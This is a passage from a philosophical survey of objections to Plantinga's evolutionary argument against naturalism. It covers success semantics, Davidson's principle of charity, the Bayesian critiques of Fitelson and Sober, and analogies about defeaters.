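Miller (2014) raises a different objection in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*. Law argues that evolved faculties are probably reliable if naturalism, evolution and his conceptual link are all true. But Plantinga asks how probable reliability is given naturalism and evolution alone, so Law also needs the link to be probable on those assumptions. Miller compares Law to someone defending Liam, whom a security camera filmed at the scene of a robbery. An identical twin with a criminal record would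 explain the footage perfectly, but suggesting this does little to help Liam unless there is some reason to think the twin exists.

Miller then argues that Law's link is improbable. A conceptual link between content and behavior might favor true beliefs, as Law proposes, or it might do the reverse and favor false ones. Miller sees no reason to prefer the first, so he gives Law's version a probability of at most 0.5 if any such link exists. He also thinks the chance that any such link exists is less than 0.5, which makes the overall probability of Law's link at most 0.25.

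The two links are not equally plausible. Under the mirror-image link, a man who badly wanted water and walked south would probably believe there was no water there, and we could no longer understand him as walking south because he was thirsty. We rely on Law's version whenever we work out what people think from what they do. Also, a claim about what beliefs are has an objective probability of either 1 or 0, so Miller's 0.25 can only express uncertainty about which it is.

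Miller also presents Law with a dilemma about the strength of the link. If the link makes Plantinga's stories about Paul impossible, it is too strong, because people do sometimes act usefully on false beliefs. If it only makes true beliefs more likely, they may still be unlikely. This second point is correct, but a link can be strong without being absolute. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the odds of a useful belief being true would be 1 to 9 without the link. If the link multiplies those odds by 10, they become 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53. If it multiplies them by 100, they become 100 to 9, or about 0.92, and a creature like Paul is still possible. Law never says how strong the link is and offers it only as a suggestion, but Miller doesn't show that it has to be weak.

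### Davidson's principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered a more general reason for connecting beliefs with the world. He asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose the speaker keeps repeating one word. The interpreter could work out what the word means from what he believes when he says it, or what he believes from what the word means, but she starts out knowing neither. If she assumes he is usually right about what is in front of him, and notices that he uses the word when it starts to rain, she can guess that it means "rain".

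This assumption is the principle of charity, the rule that a correct interpretation must make most of a creature's beliefs true or reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, the assumption that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence, the assumption that they mostly fit his surroundings. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter* explains that an interpreter can still identify exceptional false beliefs once she has an overall interpretation. If the speaker says "rain" when someone empties a bucket from a balcony, she can conclude that he mistook the water for rain.

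Davidson drew a conclusion about belief itself from this. In a passage quoted in *Davidson and coherence* (2012), he concluded that "most of a person's beliefs must be true", so we may presume any belief to be true if it coheres with most of the others. If he is right, any creature that has beliefs has mostly true ones, however it came about, and P(R | N and E) may be high for a reason unrelated to natural selection.

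The interpreter might share the speaker's mistakes. Two people who both thought that trees were witches would find each other's remarks about trees correct. To answer this objection, Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter who uses the same method. This interpreter would also find the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and because an omniscient being's standards are correct, the speaker really would be mostly right.

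Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism" that this works only if an omniscient interpreter actually exists, which would be awkward for a naturalist. Anthony Brueckner answered that an omniscient interpreter in some other possible world would be enough. A more basic difficulty, which neither side's case addresses, is that charity may be a rule interpreters have to follow to discover what someone believes, without being part of what makes it true that he believes it. A doctor may be able to diagnose an illness only by assuming that the patient describes his symptoms accurately, but the patient can have the illness even if his description is wrong. If beliefs are like the illness, an omniscient interpreter wouldn't need charity, because she would already know what the speaker believed.

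Davidson would deny that there is any such further fact. On his view, if a creature jumps out of the bath whenever an alligator gets in, and we say it believes only that it is eating mangoes, we have interpreted it badly. That is plausible for beliefs about things the creature meets every day, but even there, having mostly true beliefs may not be enough. A person who was right 55 percent of the time would satisfy Davidson's conclusion but not Plantinga's standard of reliability.

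According to Internet Infidels' *Evolutionary Naturalism, Theism, and Skepticism about the External World* (2000), Plantinga's argument makes sense only if selection could have produced minds whose beliefs might all be false, and Daniel Dennett doesn't suppose that it could. This overstates what Plantinga needs, since he could allow that no creature gets everything wrong and still doubt that the large majority of its beliefs are true. Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay made a more cautious claim in 2009. They compared survival to a currency whose "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances" (quoted in Boudry and Vlerick). This is a prediction about evolution rather than a guarantee that follows from the nature of belief. Biologists could test it against particular cases of useful error, and Plantinga would ask what makes the exchange rate fair.

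### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's rule

Success semantics explains what a belief means by what makes acting on it succeed. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), his contribution to a symposium with G. E. Moore. A chicken stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them, and we might say that it believes they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this is because its behavior is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. If they are, the chicken avoids being ill, and if they aren't, it misses a meal. The condition that makes the behavior useful is therefore also the condition that makes the belief true.

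Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, before turning to beliefs that people express in words. In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned it into a theory of all beliefs. As Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reports, Whyte's rule is in effect:

A belief is true in condition C if and only if C guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause will fulfill that desire.

In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) illustrates the rule with a flask. A man who believes that there is water in it will drink from it when he is thirsty. If there is water, he quenches his thirst, and if the flask is empty, he most likely doesn't. Milk would quench his thirst too, so the rule has to cover any desire, not just thirst, to establish that the belief is about water. The same belief might also lead him to pour the flask over his glasses when he wants to rinse off the dust.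 Milk would smear them, and surgical spirit would clean them but isn't safe to drink. Of these three liquids, only water makes both actions succeed, and considering more desires rules out more alternatives.

If this is what truth conditions are, it seems that creatures whose actions mostly succeed must have mostly true beliefs. But the rule guarantees only that true beliefs lead to success, and the naturalist has to infer truth from success. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a man who catches the four o'clock train although he thinks it leaves at five, because his watch is an hour fast. Defenders of the theory answer that a false belief may produce one success but not success in every action that could follow from it. The man would miss his train if he went by the station clock. So a long record of varied successes is good evidence of true belief, but a few successes in similar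 situations are not. Selection works on the situations that ancestors met, which may have been varied enough to expose false beliefs about food but not about things they seldom dealt with.

### Fixing the desires

To apply Whyte's rule, we must also know what the creature wants. We could try to work that out with a parallel rule, on which a desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the creature's beliefs were true. But to apply that rule we must already know the creature's beliefs, which are what we need Whyte's rule to identify.

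The relabeled Paul makes the same choices as the ordinary Paul, so we can't tell from those choices whether his beliefs and desires are both ordinary or both reversed. If we could find out in some other way what he wants, we would know what he believes.

Whyte tried to do this by starting with basic desires. A basic desire is for whatever would make it go away in a way that reinforces the behavior that led there. Eating, for instance, ends hunger and makes an animal more likely to return to the place where it found food. Paul's urge to run fades once he is safe, and reaching safety makes him more likely to run next time, so it is a desire for safety. It could hardly be a basic desire to be eaten, because Paul wouldn't survive to form the habit. Given his desire for safety, Paul must believe that running will keep him safe, which is true.

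Whyte's proposal has trouble with desires that are only slightly more complicated. Someone who wants real cherries may be completely satisfied by imitation ones if she can't taste the difference, but Whyte doesn't want to say that she desired imitation cherries. He therefore asked what would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell which changes would be improvements without already knowing what she wants. Chandler adds that to apply Whyte's rule to a belief, we need to know what would fulfill every desire it could combine with, and the account of basic desires covers only some of them. In the flask example, thirst may well be basic, but a desire for clean glasses surely isn't. Without that desire, we can't tell a belief about water from a belief about something drinkable.

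### True beliefs that lead to failure

Simon Blackburn objected to success semantics that a true belief may not lead to success, because a person may have any amount of "rubbish in her head" that could misdirect what she does. A man may be right that there is water in his flask and still stay thirsty because he wrongly believes that the cap unscrews to the right. Nanay describes the standard answer, which resembles solving simultaneous equations. The belief that there is water in the flask combines with the belief about the cap in one action, with a belief about where the flask is in another, and with a belief about how much it holds in a third. The truth condition of the belief about the water is whatever that belief contributes to the success of all these actions when the other beliefs are true. This deals with scattered errors, but it still needs the desires to be given, since reversing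 all the beliefs and desires together would solve the equations equally well.

An action can also fail when every belief behind it is true. Nanay imagines someone who knows that the cookies are in the cupboard and where the cupboard is, but not that its door is locked. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief was false. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If this belief is one that people must have to act, they need at most believe that they have some chance of succeeding, which can be true even when the door is locked. If it is instead defined as whatever further belief would guarantee success, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory is uninformative.

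Pascal Engel and Jérôme Dokic suggested that beliefs about obstacles are only implicit. A man who has drunk from his flask would be justified in concluding that it had no hole, even if he never thought about holes. But as González de Prado Salas points out, this justification comes from his success. The theory needs to explain the case of a man whose flask has leaked, and he can't infer that it had no hole.

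Nanay responds by giving up the claim that success determines the content of all beliefs. He limits it to the simple mental states that directly guide a movement, such as reaching for a cup, and says that accurate ones make success more likely. A naturalist can accept this weaker connection, because selection doesn't require an animal to succeed every time. But it is harder to use as a definition of content, because a belief isn't about everything that makes success more likely. The man is more likely to succeed in drinking if the flask has no hole, but his belief that there is water in it isn't about holes.

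### Rough accuracy and remote beliefs

Success often requires only that a belief be close to the truth. Law's walker may believe the water is five miles away when it is really four and a half. His belief is strictly false, but he will find the water if he keeps his eyes open. Law adds that the man may have no concept of miles and may simply believe, truly, that there is reachable water "thataway". His success is much better evidence for this vaguer belief than for the exact one. Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolution can produce methods of judgment that trade some accuracy for speed, and beliefs that are only roughly right, but they object to Plantinga's treating reliability as all or nothing. A creature with such beliefs might have few that are exactly true and still be reliable about where the water is.

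Beliefs that have little to do with action are harder to defend in this way. One example, from Ramsey, is the belief that Caesar was murdered. It might help someone win a quiz, but success there depends on matching the answer on the quizmaster's card. If the card were wrong, a contestant would do better by making the same mistake. The success of some other actions, such as digging for evidence, does depend on how Caesar died, but most people who believe he was murdered will never take such actions. Ramsey's decision to set aside beliefs expressed in words therefore looks wise.

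Davidson's principle of charity covers more beliefs, because it lets us presume that a belief is true if it coheres with most of a person's other beliefs. But coherence alone isn't enough to decide between beliefs that are remote from everyday life. Naturalism and theism, for example, both cohere with everything a competent person believes about flasks, trains and tigers.

### Whether these theories exclude the relabeled Paul

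If charity helps to determine what a creature believes, the completely relabeled Paul is not a real possibility. An interpreter who saw what causes his beliefs and what they lead him to expect would credit him with ordinary ones, and the account that reverses his beliefs and desires would be a mistranslation. Success semantics gives the same result if something like Whyte's basic desires can determine what Paul wants, while Law's link gives it only after his desires have been determined.

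Each of these theories allows some kinds of widespread error. Paul can still believe that trees are witches, since he is right about where they are and whether he can climb them. Boudry and Vlerick's example of the calculator with swapped keys has the same limit. We can tell from the circuits which key represents 3, but we could not tell what a key represents if it had never been connected to them.

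Plantinga answers that naturalism doesn't include any of these theories. In an essay for Internet Infidels, he says that "something beyond sensible naturalism" would be needed to make the content of a useful brain state likely to be true. Law, Davidson and Whyte can each reply that their theory adds to naturalism only an account of what it is to have a belief, which is the same for naturalists and theists. This reply is good if any of their theories is correct, but each theory has serious gaps.

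Plantinga could give a better answer by granting the theories and asking which beliefs they protect. They best protect beliefs like the chicken's about caterpillars and the walker's about water, where behavior, perception and success all bear on the content. Such beliefs may be so numerous that the great majority of a creature's beliefs are true, in which case Plantinga's first step is false as he states it. But the theories do little to protect a belief in naturalism, which could be false without ever leading anyone to look for water in the wrong place.

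## Objections to the use of probability

Most critics so far have disputed the value of P(R | N and E). Others question what Plantinga can infer from a low value, or whether this probability has a value at all. His preliminary argument of 1993, that N and E is probably false, uses more probabilities than his main argument, so it can fail in more ways.

### Bayes' theorem and the preliminary argument

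The preliminary argument treats R as evidence and asks how probable N and E is in light of it. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives the answer:

P(N and E | R) = P(R | N and E) × P(N and E) / P(R)

Here P(N and E) is the prior probability of N and E, meaning its probability before we take R into account. P(R) is the prior probability of R.

Plantinga argued that P(R | N and E) is low, and he put P(R) very close to 1 because we believe R. He gave no figure for the prior probability of N and E, but called it "comparable" to that of traditional theism, the belief in a God who made human beings in his image and gave them some of his powers as a knower. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "low" means 0.2, "close to 1" means 0.95, and the prior is 0.5. Then:

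P(N and E | R) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11

The prior seems to matter very little. It cannot be greater than 1, so the result cannot exceed 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. It looked as though a naturalist would have to admit that her view was probably false, however plausible she had found it before.

### A contradiction among the figures

Fitelson and Sober showed that these figures cannot all be right. Plantinga had treated N and E and traditional theism as the only two significant alternatives. If they cover every possibility and are about equally probable, each has a prior of 0.5. We can then work out P(R) as a weighted average. Even if theism guarantees that our faculties are reliable, the result is:

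P(R) = (0.2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.6

So P(R) cannot be close to 1. It could reach 0.95 only if P(R | N and E) were 0.9, and Plantinga's argument requires that probability to be low.

Fitelson and Sober considered whether Plantinga could avoid the contradiction by admitting a third hypothesis. If P(R) is 0.95, the chance that R is false is 0.05. Given N and E, R has a 0.8 chance of being false, so the prior of N and E can be at most 0.05/0.8, or 0.0625. If theism has the same prior, the third hypothesis must have a prior of at least 0.875. Once we take R into account, the third hypothesis's probability rises to about 0.92 (assuming it guarantees R), while theism has about 0.07 and N and E about 0.01. If a low probability were enough to reject naturalism, we would also have to reject theism, in favor of a hypothesis that nobody has described.

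Plantinga suggested to Fitelson and Sober another way to avoid the contradiction, which is to take "comparable" to mean only that a person doesn't believe the two priors are very different. She might place both somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95 and be unable to say more. But the other figures still require a prior of 0.0625 for N and E and 0.9375 for theism, which makes theism fifteen times as probable before R is considered. No naturalist would accept that starting point. Darwin's Doubt would also become unnecessary, because with these priors N and E would be improbable even if it made reliable faculties certain.

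### The error that Plantinga admitted

In reply, Plantinga (2003) conceded in *Probability and defeaters* that he had confused the unconditional probability of R with its probability given our background knowledge. We are nearly certain of R because of what we already know about human beings, but Bayes' theorem, as he used it, requires the probability R would have without that knowledge.

Fitelson and Sober illustrate the mistake with a wet sidewalk. Suppose that in the umbrella owner's town the sidewalk is wet on 40 mornings out of 100: the 30 when it rains, and 10 others when someone has washed the street. If she sees a wet sidewalk, the probability that it has rained is 1 × 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. But suppose she reasons that the probability of a wet sidewalk must be 1 because she can see that it is wet. The same formula then gives 1 × 0.3 / 1, or 0.3, which is the probability she started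 with, so a wet sidewalk would be no evidence of rain. Similarly, if we set P(R) at nearly 1 before we start, R can hardly support any hypothesis, including theism.

With equal priors, N and E are still improbable given R after the error is corrected, since P(R) is 0.6 and P(N and E | R) is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.17. But the error had hidden how much this result depends on the prior. A naturalist who starts by giving N and E a probability of 0.9 would put P(R) at 0.28 and P(N and E | R) at about 0.64, so she could accept Plantinga's low estimate and still think her view more likely true than false.

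If we instead include our background knowledge in every term, the evidence that makes us sure of R would also make R very probable given N and E, so conditioning on R would barely change the probability of N and E.

Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, describes the preliminary argument more modestly, as an attempt to show that our rational faculties are evidence for theism over naturalism. Fitelson and Sober considered an argument of this kind. It claims that:

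P(R | theism) × P(theism) > P(R | N and E) × P(N and E)

This comparison doesn't involve P(R), so the admitted error cannot arise. If the priors are equal, theism is favored whenever it makes R more probable than naturalism does.

Fitelson and Sober doubted that anyone could justify equal priors. If priors are objective, it is hard to see what evidence could determine them, and if they are only degrees of belief, a naturalist may simply have different ones. They also objected that the same reasoning would let us replace any probabilistic scientific theory. Quantum mechanics may make an experimental result only very probable, while the hypothesis that God willed that result makes it certain. Few people would give up quantum mechanics for this reason, and Fitelson and Sober asked why the human mind should be a special case.

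The comparison also depends on what God does. If he started evolution and then left it alone, his existence makes no difference to the minds it produces, and R is as probable as it would be without him. Plantinga needs a God who makes sure that human faculties are reliable.

These objections don't affect the main argument, because it uses neither P(R) nor the prior probability of N and E. Plantinga also says the main argument works whether P(R | N and E) is low or inscrutable, whereas the preliminary argument needs a low value, because Bayes' theorem gives no result if we can't assign any value to one of its terms. As Fitelson and Sober noticed, Plantinga therefore weakened the preliminary argument when he suggested that the probability might be inscrutable if beliefs don't affect behavior.

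### One claim about reliability or many

R summarizes how reliable our cognitive faculties are across many subjects. Human beings are very good at recognizing faces and much worse at some other tasks, so Fitelson and Sober proposed replacing R with a list of separate claims, R₁, R₂ and so on, each stating how reliable we are on one subject. Plantinga did not object and divided R this way himself.

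The division shows why a low probability need not be a fault in a theory. Suppose that evolutionary naturalism predicts each claim on the list with a probability of 0.99, and that the claims are independent given the theory. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each claim:

| Number of claims | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
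| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

Any good theory would face the same result. A meteorologist whose forecasts are right 99 percent of the time will almost certainly get at least one in a thousand wrong, and nobody would dismiss her for that.

A more detailed description of human reliability can also change which theory predicts it better. Suppose that people are reliable about everyday practical matters but, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued, make systematic errors when they judge probabilities. Imagine that on N and E, practical reliability has a probability of 0.6 and the errors have a probability of 0.9 given that reliability, so the probability of both is 0.54. If the corresponding figures on theism are 0.95 and 0.3, the probability of both is about 0.29. Theism would then predict practical reliability better but the whole pattern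 worse. A theist could add that God had reasons to allow these errors, but Fitelson and Sober pointed out that we can construct a theology to predict anything.

This is a good objection to using R as evidence for theism, but it does little to weaken the main argument. In that argument, Plantinga asks whether the great bulk of our beliefs are true, not whether every claim on a detailed list is. If we have an independent 0.99 chance of being reliable on each of 100 subjects, the chance that we are reliable on all of them is only 0.37, but we are almost certain to be reliable on at least 75. So the small numbers in the table do not make R improbable, though a naturalist who wants to show that R is probable still has to defend the 0.99.

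Fitelson and Sober raised a further problem about what R measures. They distinguished reliability, the chance that a belief is true given that a creature holds it, from sensitivity, the chance that the creature holds the belief given that it is true. Take again the creature that believes a predator is near on 95 percent of the occasions when one is and 5 percent of those when none is. Where predators are near half the time, its beliefs that one is near are true 95 percent of the time. If it moves to a valley where they are near only one time in a hundred, the figure becomes:

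(0.95 × 0.01) / [(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99)] ≈ 0.16

The creature's eyes and brain haven't changed, and it still notices 95 percent of predators, but most of its alarms are now false. Fitelson and Sober thought sensitivity would usually be the more stable measure of a faculty. This affects both of Plantinga's arguments, because P(R | N and E) depends partly on the frequency of the things a creature looks out for, as well as on how its mind evolved.

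### When truth makes no difference to selection

Both arguments also rely on Churchland's remark that truth "takes the hindmost." Fitelson and Sober read her as claiming that once we know what behavior a set of beliefs produces, learning whether the beliefs are true tells us nothing more about whether they will evolve. Statisticians say that behavior "screens off" truth. Plantinga inferred from this that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones, but that doesn't follow.

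Suppose there are 200 possible ways of forming beliefs, 100 that give mostly true beliefs and 100 that give mostly false ones. Adaptive behavior results from 80 of the first group and 30 of the second. Selection responds only to behavior, so each way that produces adaptive behavior has a 0.5 chance of spreading, and each of the others has a 0.1 chance.

| | Mostly true | Mostly false |
|---|---|---|
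| Chance of spreading if behavior is adaptive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of spreading if it is not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportion with adaptive behavior | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Overall chance of spreading | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The overall chance of spreading is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.42, for the mostly true ways and (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7), or 0.22, for the mostly false ways. The mostly true ways are nearly twice as likely to spread, even though truth makes no difference in the first two rows.

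Fitelson and Sober compared this to a barometer. A low reading raises the probability of rain tomorrow, because low readings and storms tend to occur together, but it doesn't change that probability if we already know that a storm is coming.

In the example of the 200 ways of forming beliefs, half produce mostly true beliefs and half produce mostly false ones, which is roughly what Plantinga assumes. Nunley reports that Plantinga answered the objection that selection can act only on available traits by saying that the chance that faculties producing mostly false beliefs were available was "not much lower" than the chance for those producing mostly true ones. Even on that assumption, we can't infer that true and false beliefs are equally likely to evolve.

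The figures 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, however, and the result depends on them more than on anything else in the table. If 30 of the mostly true ways also produced adaptive behavior, the two overall chances would be the same. Plantinga's argument for semantic epiphenomenalism is in effect an argument that those two figures are equal. Fitelson and Sober therefore showed that he needs this argument and cannot get his conclusion just from the fact that selection acts only on behavior.

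### Whether the probability exists if God's existence is necessary

Plantinga holds that God's existence is not contingent, so God exists either in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been, or in none. In *The modality of theism and probabilistic natural theology*, Wunder (2015) argues that this is a serious problem for the evolutionary argument.

The objective probability of an impossible claim is 0. If theism is necessarily true, naturalism is impossible, so P(N and E) is 0. The definition of conditional probability then gives:

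P(R | N and E) = P(R and N and E) / P(N and E) = 0/0

If naturalism is impossible, P(N and E) is zero, so P(R | N and E) is undefined and Plantinga's first step, the claim that it is low, is false. The first step can therefore be true only if naturalism is possible. But if God's existence isn't contingent, naturalism is possible only if God exists in no possible world, so the first step implies that theism is necessarily false.

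This affects both arguments, since both use P(R | N and E). It also leaves the preliminary argument without comparable priors, because the objective probability of theism would have to be 0 or 1.

*Response to Wunder* (Hendricks, 2018) reports that Plantinga conceded the point to Wunder in correspondence and suggested reading the probabilities as epistemic. This is a sensible change. Mathematicians don't know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, though the answer is necessarily yes or necessarily no. A mathematician can still say that if there is an exception, it is probably an enormous number. The remark describes what it would be reasonable to expect, and it makes sense even if exceptions are impossible.

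But Plantinga had presented the argument in terms of objective probability, and the change creates a problem for it. An epistemic probability depends on what a person has reason to believe, so a naturalist with good reason to accept a causal theory of content could reasonably give P(R | N and E) a higher value than Plantinga does.

Another possible reply is to reject the definition of conditional probability that leads to 0/0. In *Wunder's probability objection*, Bosse (2018) points out that Wunder assumes one of several systems of probability axioms. Karl Popper, for example, treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, so it can be defined even when the condition has a probability of 0. If someone picks a point on a globe at random, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, but if it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere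 is surely one-half. A random point could fall on the equator, however, whereas Plantinga thinks naturalism could not be true. In Popper's system, every claim has a probability of 1 given a contradiction. Plantinga would therefore have to treat naturalism as impossible but not contradictory, and explain what determines the probability of reliable faculties in a case that could never arise.

Hendricks grants Wunder's objection and avoids it by replacing N with a weaker claim, which he calls Divine Distance, that neither God nor anything like him ensures that his creatures' faculties are reliable, either by intervening or by ordering the world from the beginning. Every naturalist must accept this claim, but it could also be true if God exists and leaves his creatures' minds to develop unaided. Its probability therefore need not be 0 even if theism is necessary. Hendricks keeps Plantinga's assumption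 of materialism and argues that Plantinga's reasons for thinking reliability improbable apply equally well, because evolution would still be unguided and the content of beliefs would still have no clear connection with behavior.

This is the neatest of the three replies because it keeps objective probability and its usual definition. Its conclusion also applies to theists who think God takes no interest in how minds develop. The reply wouldn't help a theist who holds that God necessarily creates human beings in his image, since Divine Distance might then be impossible too. But Hendricks knows of no one who holds this view, and someone who thinks God was free to create nothing has good reason to reject it.

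### An improbable card

Even if Plantinga's estimate is right and the probability has a clear meaning, an improbable outcome may not discredit a well-supported theory. Fitelson and Sober observed that the chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a shuffled deck is only 1 in 52. If you draw it, you shouldn't conclude that something is wrong with the deck, provided that you have independent evidence that the deck is standard.

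Drawing the seven of diamonds gives you little reason to doubt that a deck is standard, even if another theory predicts the card perfectly. If you had thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the deck consisted entirely of sevens of diamonds, the draw would raise that probability only to about 0.005, although it is 52 times as likely with that deck as with a standard one. Similarly, there is much evidence that the human mind evolved, and Fitelson and Sober concluded that if evolution was unlikely to produce reliable minds, we should accept that it sometimes has unlikely results. They added that we must also judge naturalism by all the relevant evidence, not just R. So even a correct proof that P(N and E | R) is low would not show that N and E is improbable given all the evidence.

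Fitelson and Sober made a parallel objection to the main argument. Even if P(R | N and E) is low, a naturalist may have other reasons to believe R, or may be entitled to believe it without any argument. They complained that Plantinga never defended his 1993 assumption that such a person "has no other information about R". *What, however, is the EAAN?* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012) quotes a passage from that time in which he made the probability conditional on N, E and a further claim about what cognitive faculties we have and what sorts of beliefs they produce. This claim adds information to N and E, but does not include whether the beliefs are true.

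Nunley, who defends Plantinga, agrees that a low probability doesn't always give someone a reason for doubt. A man who remembers drawing an ace on his first try last night can still believe he did, although it was unlikely, because he can rely on his memory. A naturalist who has begun to doubt all her faculties at once has nothing comparable to rely on.

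## From a low probability to a reason to doubt one's faculties

Even if P(R | N and E) is low, or nobody can say what it is, Plantinga still has to show that a naturalist who accepts this has a reason to stop trusting her own mind. *Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt* calls this step the Defeater Thesis. Plantinga supports it mainly by comparing the naturalist with people in other situations, and Nunley, who defends him, reads the whole argument as one from analogy.

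### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief is false, while an undercutting defeater removes the grounds for a belief without suggesting that it is false. In *Debunking Morality*, Moon gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees a widget that looks red and believes it is red. The foreman then tells him that red lights are shining on the widgets. The widget may still be red, but it would look red under those lights even if it were white, so the visitor has an undercutting defeater. If the foreman had said that the factory makes only white widgets, the visitor would have had a rebutting defeater.

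If a naturalist put P(R | N and E) at 0.1 and had nothing else to go on, she would have a reason to think R is false. If she couldn't assign any value, she would at most have a reason to stop relying on R. Plantinga needs only the weaker result, because he concludes that she should withhold belief in R rather than deny it.

A defeater can undermine your confidence in a belief without making the belief improbable. Plantinga imagines that you think someone is an excellent swimmer because he is a lifeguard. You then learn that he is Frisian and that 45 percent of Frisian lifeguards are poor swimmers. You can no longer be confident that he swims well, even though the other 55 percent are not poor swimmers. The example supports Plantinga's argument on his alternative estimate of 0.55 for P(R | N and E), since a person who had only that figure to go on could hardly be confident in her faculties.

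If you then learn that the lifeguard graduated from a course that only excellent swimmers can pass, your confidence returns. Plantinga calls this sort of information a defeater-defeater.

### The demon, the thermometer and the radio

Plantinga's first analogy comes from Descartes. A man believes that he was created by an evil demon who enjoys making creatures that have mainly false beliefs but think they are excellent knowers. Plantinga says that this man has a defeater for R, and so does someone who believes that scientists from Alpha Centauri have captured him and are giving him mostly false beliefs. As in the naturalist's case, the doubt concerns where a mind's beliefs come from and covers all its faculties at once. But on his own view, the demon's creatures have mainly false beliefs, so the man can infer that he is unreliable. Merricks points out that Plantinga claims only that the reliability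 of evolved minds is improbable or that we can't estimate its probability.

Plantinga adds that a person can have a defeater for R without believing in the demon, as long as she has considered the possibility and can't say how probable it is. This condition is too easy to meet. Theists can't easily assign a probability to the demon either, so anyone who had read Descartes might have a defeater for R without thinking about evolution. Merricks answers that someone who knows her faculties are reliable can rule out the demon on that basis, and that Plantinga can't start by assuming she doesn't know this.

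In the second analogy, you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner is a Luddite who wants to disrupt modern technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable, though you don't know how many. The thermometer reads 30 degrees Fahrenheit, and you have no other information about the temperature outside. Plantinga expects you not to believe the reading, even though the probability that the thermometer is reliable is inscrutable. But the owner wants some of his instruments to fail, whereas nobody is trying to deceive the products of unguided evolution. You could also check the thermometer against another one, but the naturalist has no second mind with which to check the first.

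In the third analogy, a space traveler lands on a distant planet and finds something like a radio. It produces English sentences about things like the weather in Beijing or whether Caesar ate eggs on toast the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She is impressed and believes them. Then she realizes that she has no idea who made the device or what it is for. Plantinga concludes that she now has a defeater for her trust in it.

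This case has no saboteur, so it is closer to unguided evolution. However, the traveler never had a good reason to believe the radio, which reports only things she can't check. If it had also reported the temperature outside her ship correctly for a hundred days, she could reasonably trust its next report without knowing who built it. People similarly relied on their eyes before anyone had a good theory of how eyes came about.

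### When low and unknown probabilities do not matter

Low or inscrutable conditional probabilities don't always produce defeaters. Merricks calls the claim that they do the Obviously False Claim, and Plantinga rejects it too, so he can't use it to defend his second step. Merricks remembers once giving a conference paper that was exactly 3,004 words long. The probability that he did so, given that he is under seven feet tall, is low or inscrutable, but this gives him no reason to doubt his memory. Similarly, a card player who looks at her hand has no reason to doubt what she sees, however improbable that hand was.

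The rule fails even when the belief in question is R. Moon reports another of Merricks's examples, in which someone accepts that human beings exist. Most existing things, such as rocks and clouds, have no reliable cognitive faculties, so the probability of R given only that human beings exist is low, but nobody has to doubt her faculties for that reason.

Fitelson and Sober illustrate inscrutable probabilities with someone who knows the theory of special relativity well and also knows that birds fly. She probably has no idea what the probability of special relativity is given that birds fly, and she doesn't need to know it to go on believing the theory. They argue that Plantinga mistakenly treats ignorance of a probability as a guide to what we should believe, and they compare this to the mistake of using the principle of indifference to derive probabilities from ignorance.

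The example shows that an inscrutable probability isn't enough for a defeater, but such a probability can still matter. Sabotage is relevant to a thermometer's reliability in a way that birds are not relevant to special relativity. If you can't estimate how reliable a sabotaged thermometer is and have no other evidence, you should not trust it. Plantinga therefore has to show that the naturalist's ignorance is more like the thermometer owner's.

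The philosopher William Alston also doubted that Plantinga had shown this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Alston argued that Plantinga had poorly supported the claim that the probability is low, and that if the probability is inscrutable, it has no clear bearing on whether a naturalist has a defeater. Alston allowed that Plantinga could still argue that someone who insists on N and E can keep her beliefs internally rational only by giving up R. Plantinga replied that this was "the heart of what I am after."

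The reply states what Plantinga wants to prove, but it doesn't remove Alston's difficulty. A woman can, without contradicting herself, believe N, E and R and admit that she can't estimate P(R | N and E). Moon suggests that Plantinga may have dropped "or inscrutable" from later versions because the second step is more plausible without it. But the argument then depends entirely on Plantinga's case for a low probability, and he offers only vague estimates of that probability.

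### A telephone from a bad manufacturer

Merricks agrees that we should be agnostic about the reliability of Plantinga's imaginary creatures on another planet, but he thinks this is because we have no evidence about them, not because we have a defeater. The naturalist starts from a better position because she trusted her own faculties before she heard of the argument, and Plantinga holds that this trust is properly basic, meaning reasonable without supporting evidence.

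To make the two cases comparable, Merricks supposes that we have lived among the creatures and have good reason to think them reliable, and then learn that they evolved in a way that made this improbable. It isn't obvious that we should stop thinking them reliable. If Merricks learned that his brother was made by a demon whose creatures are probably unreliable, he would conclude that his brother was reliable anyway.

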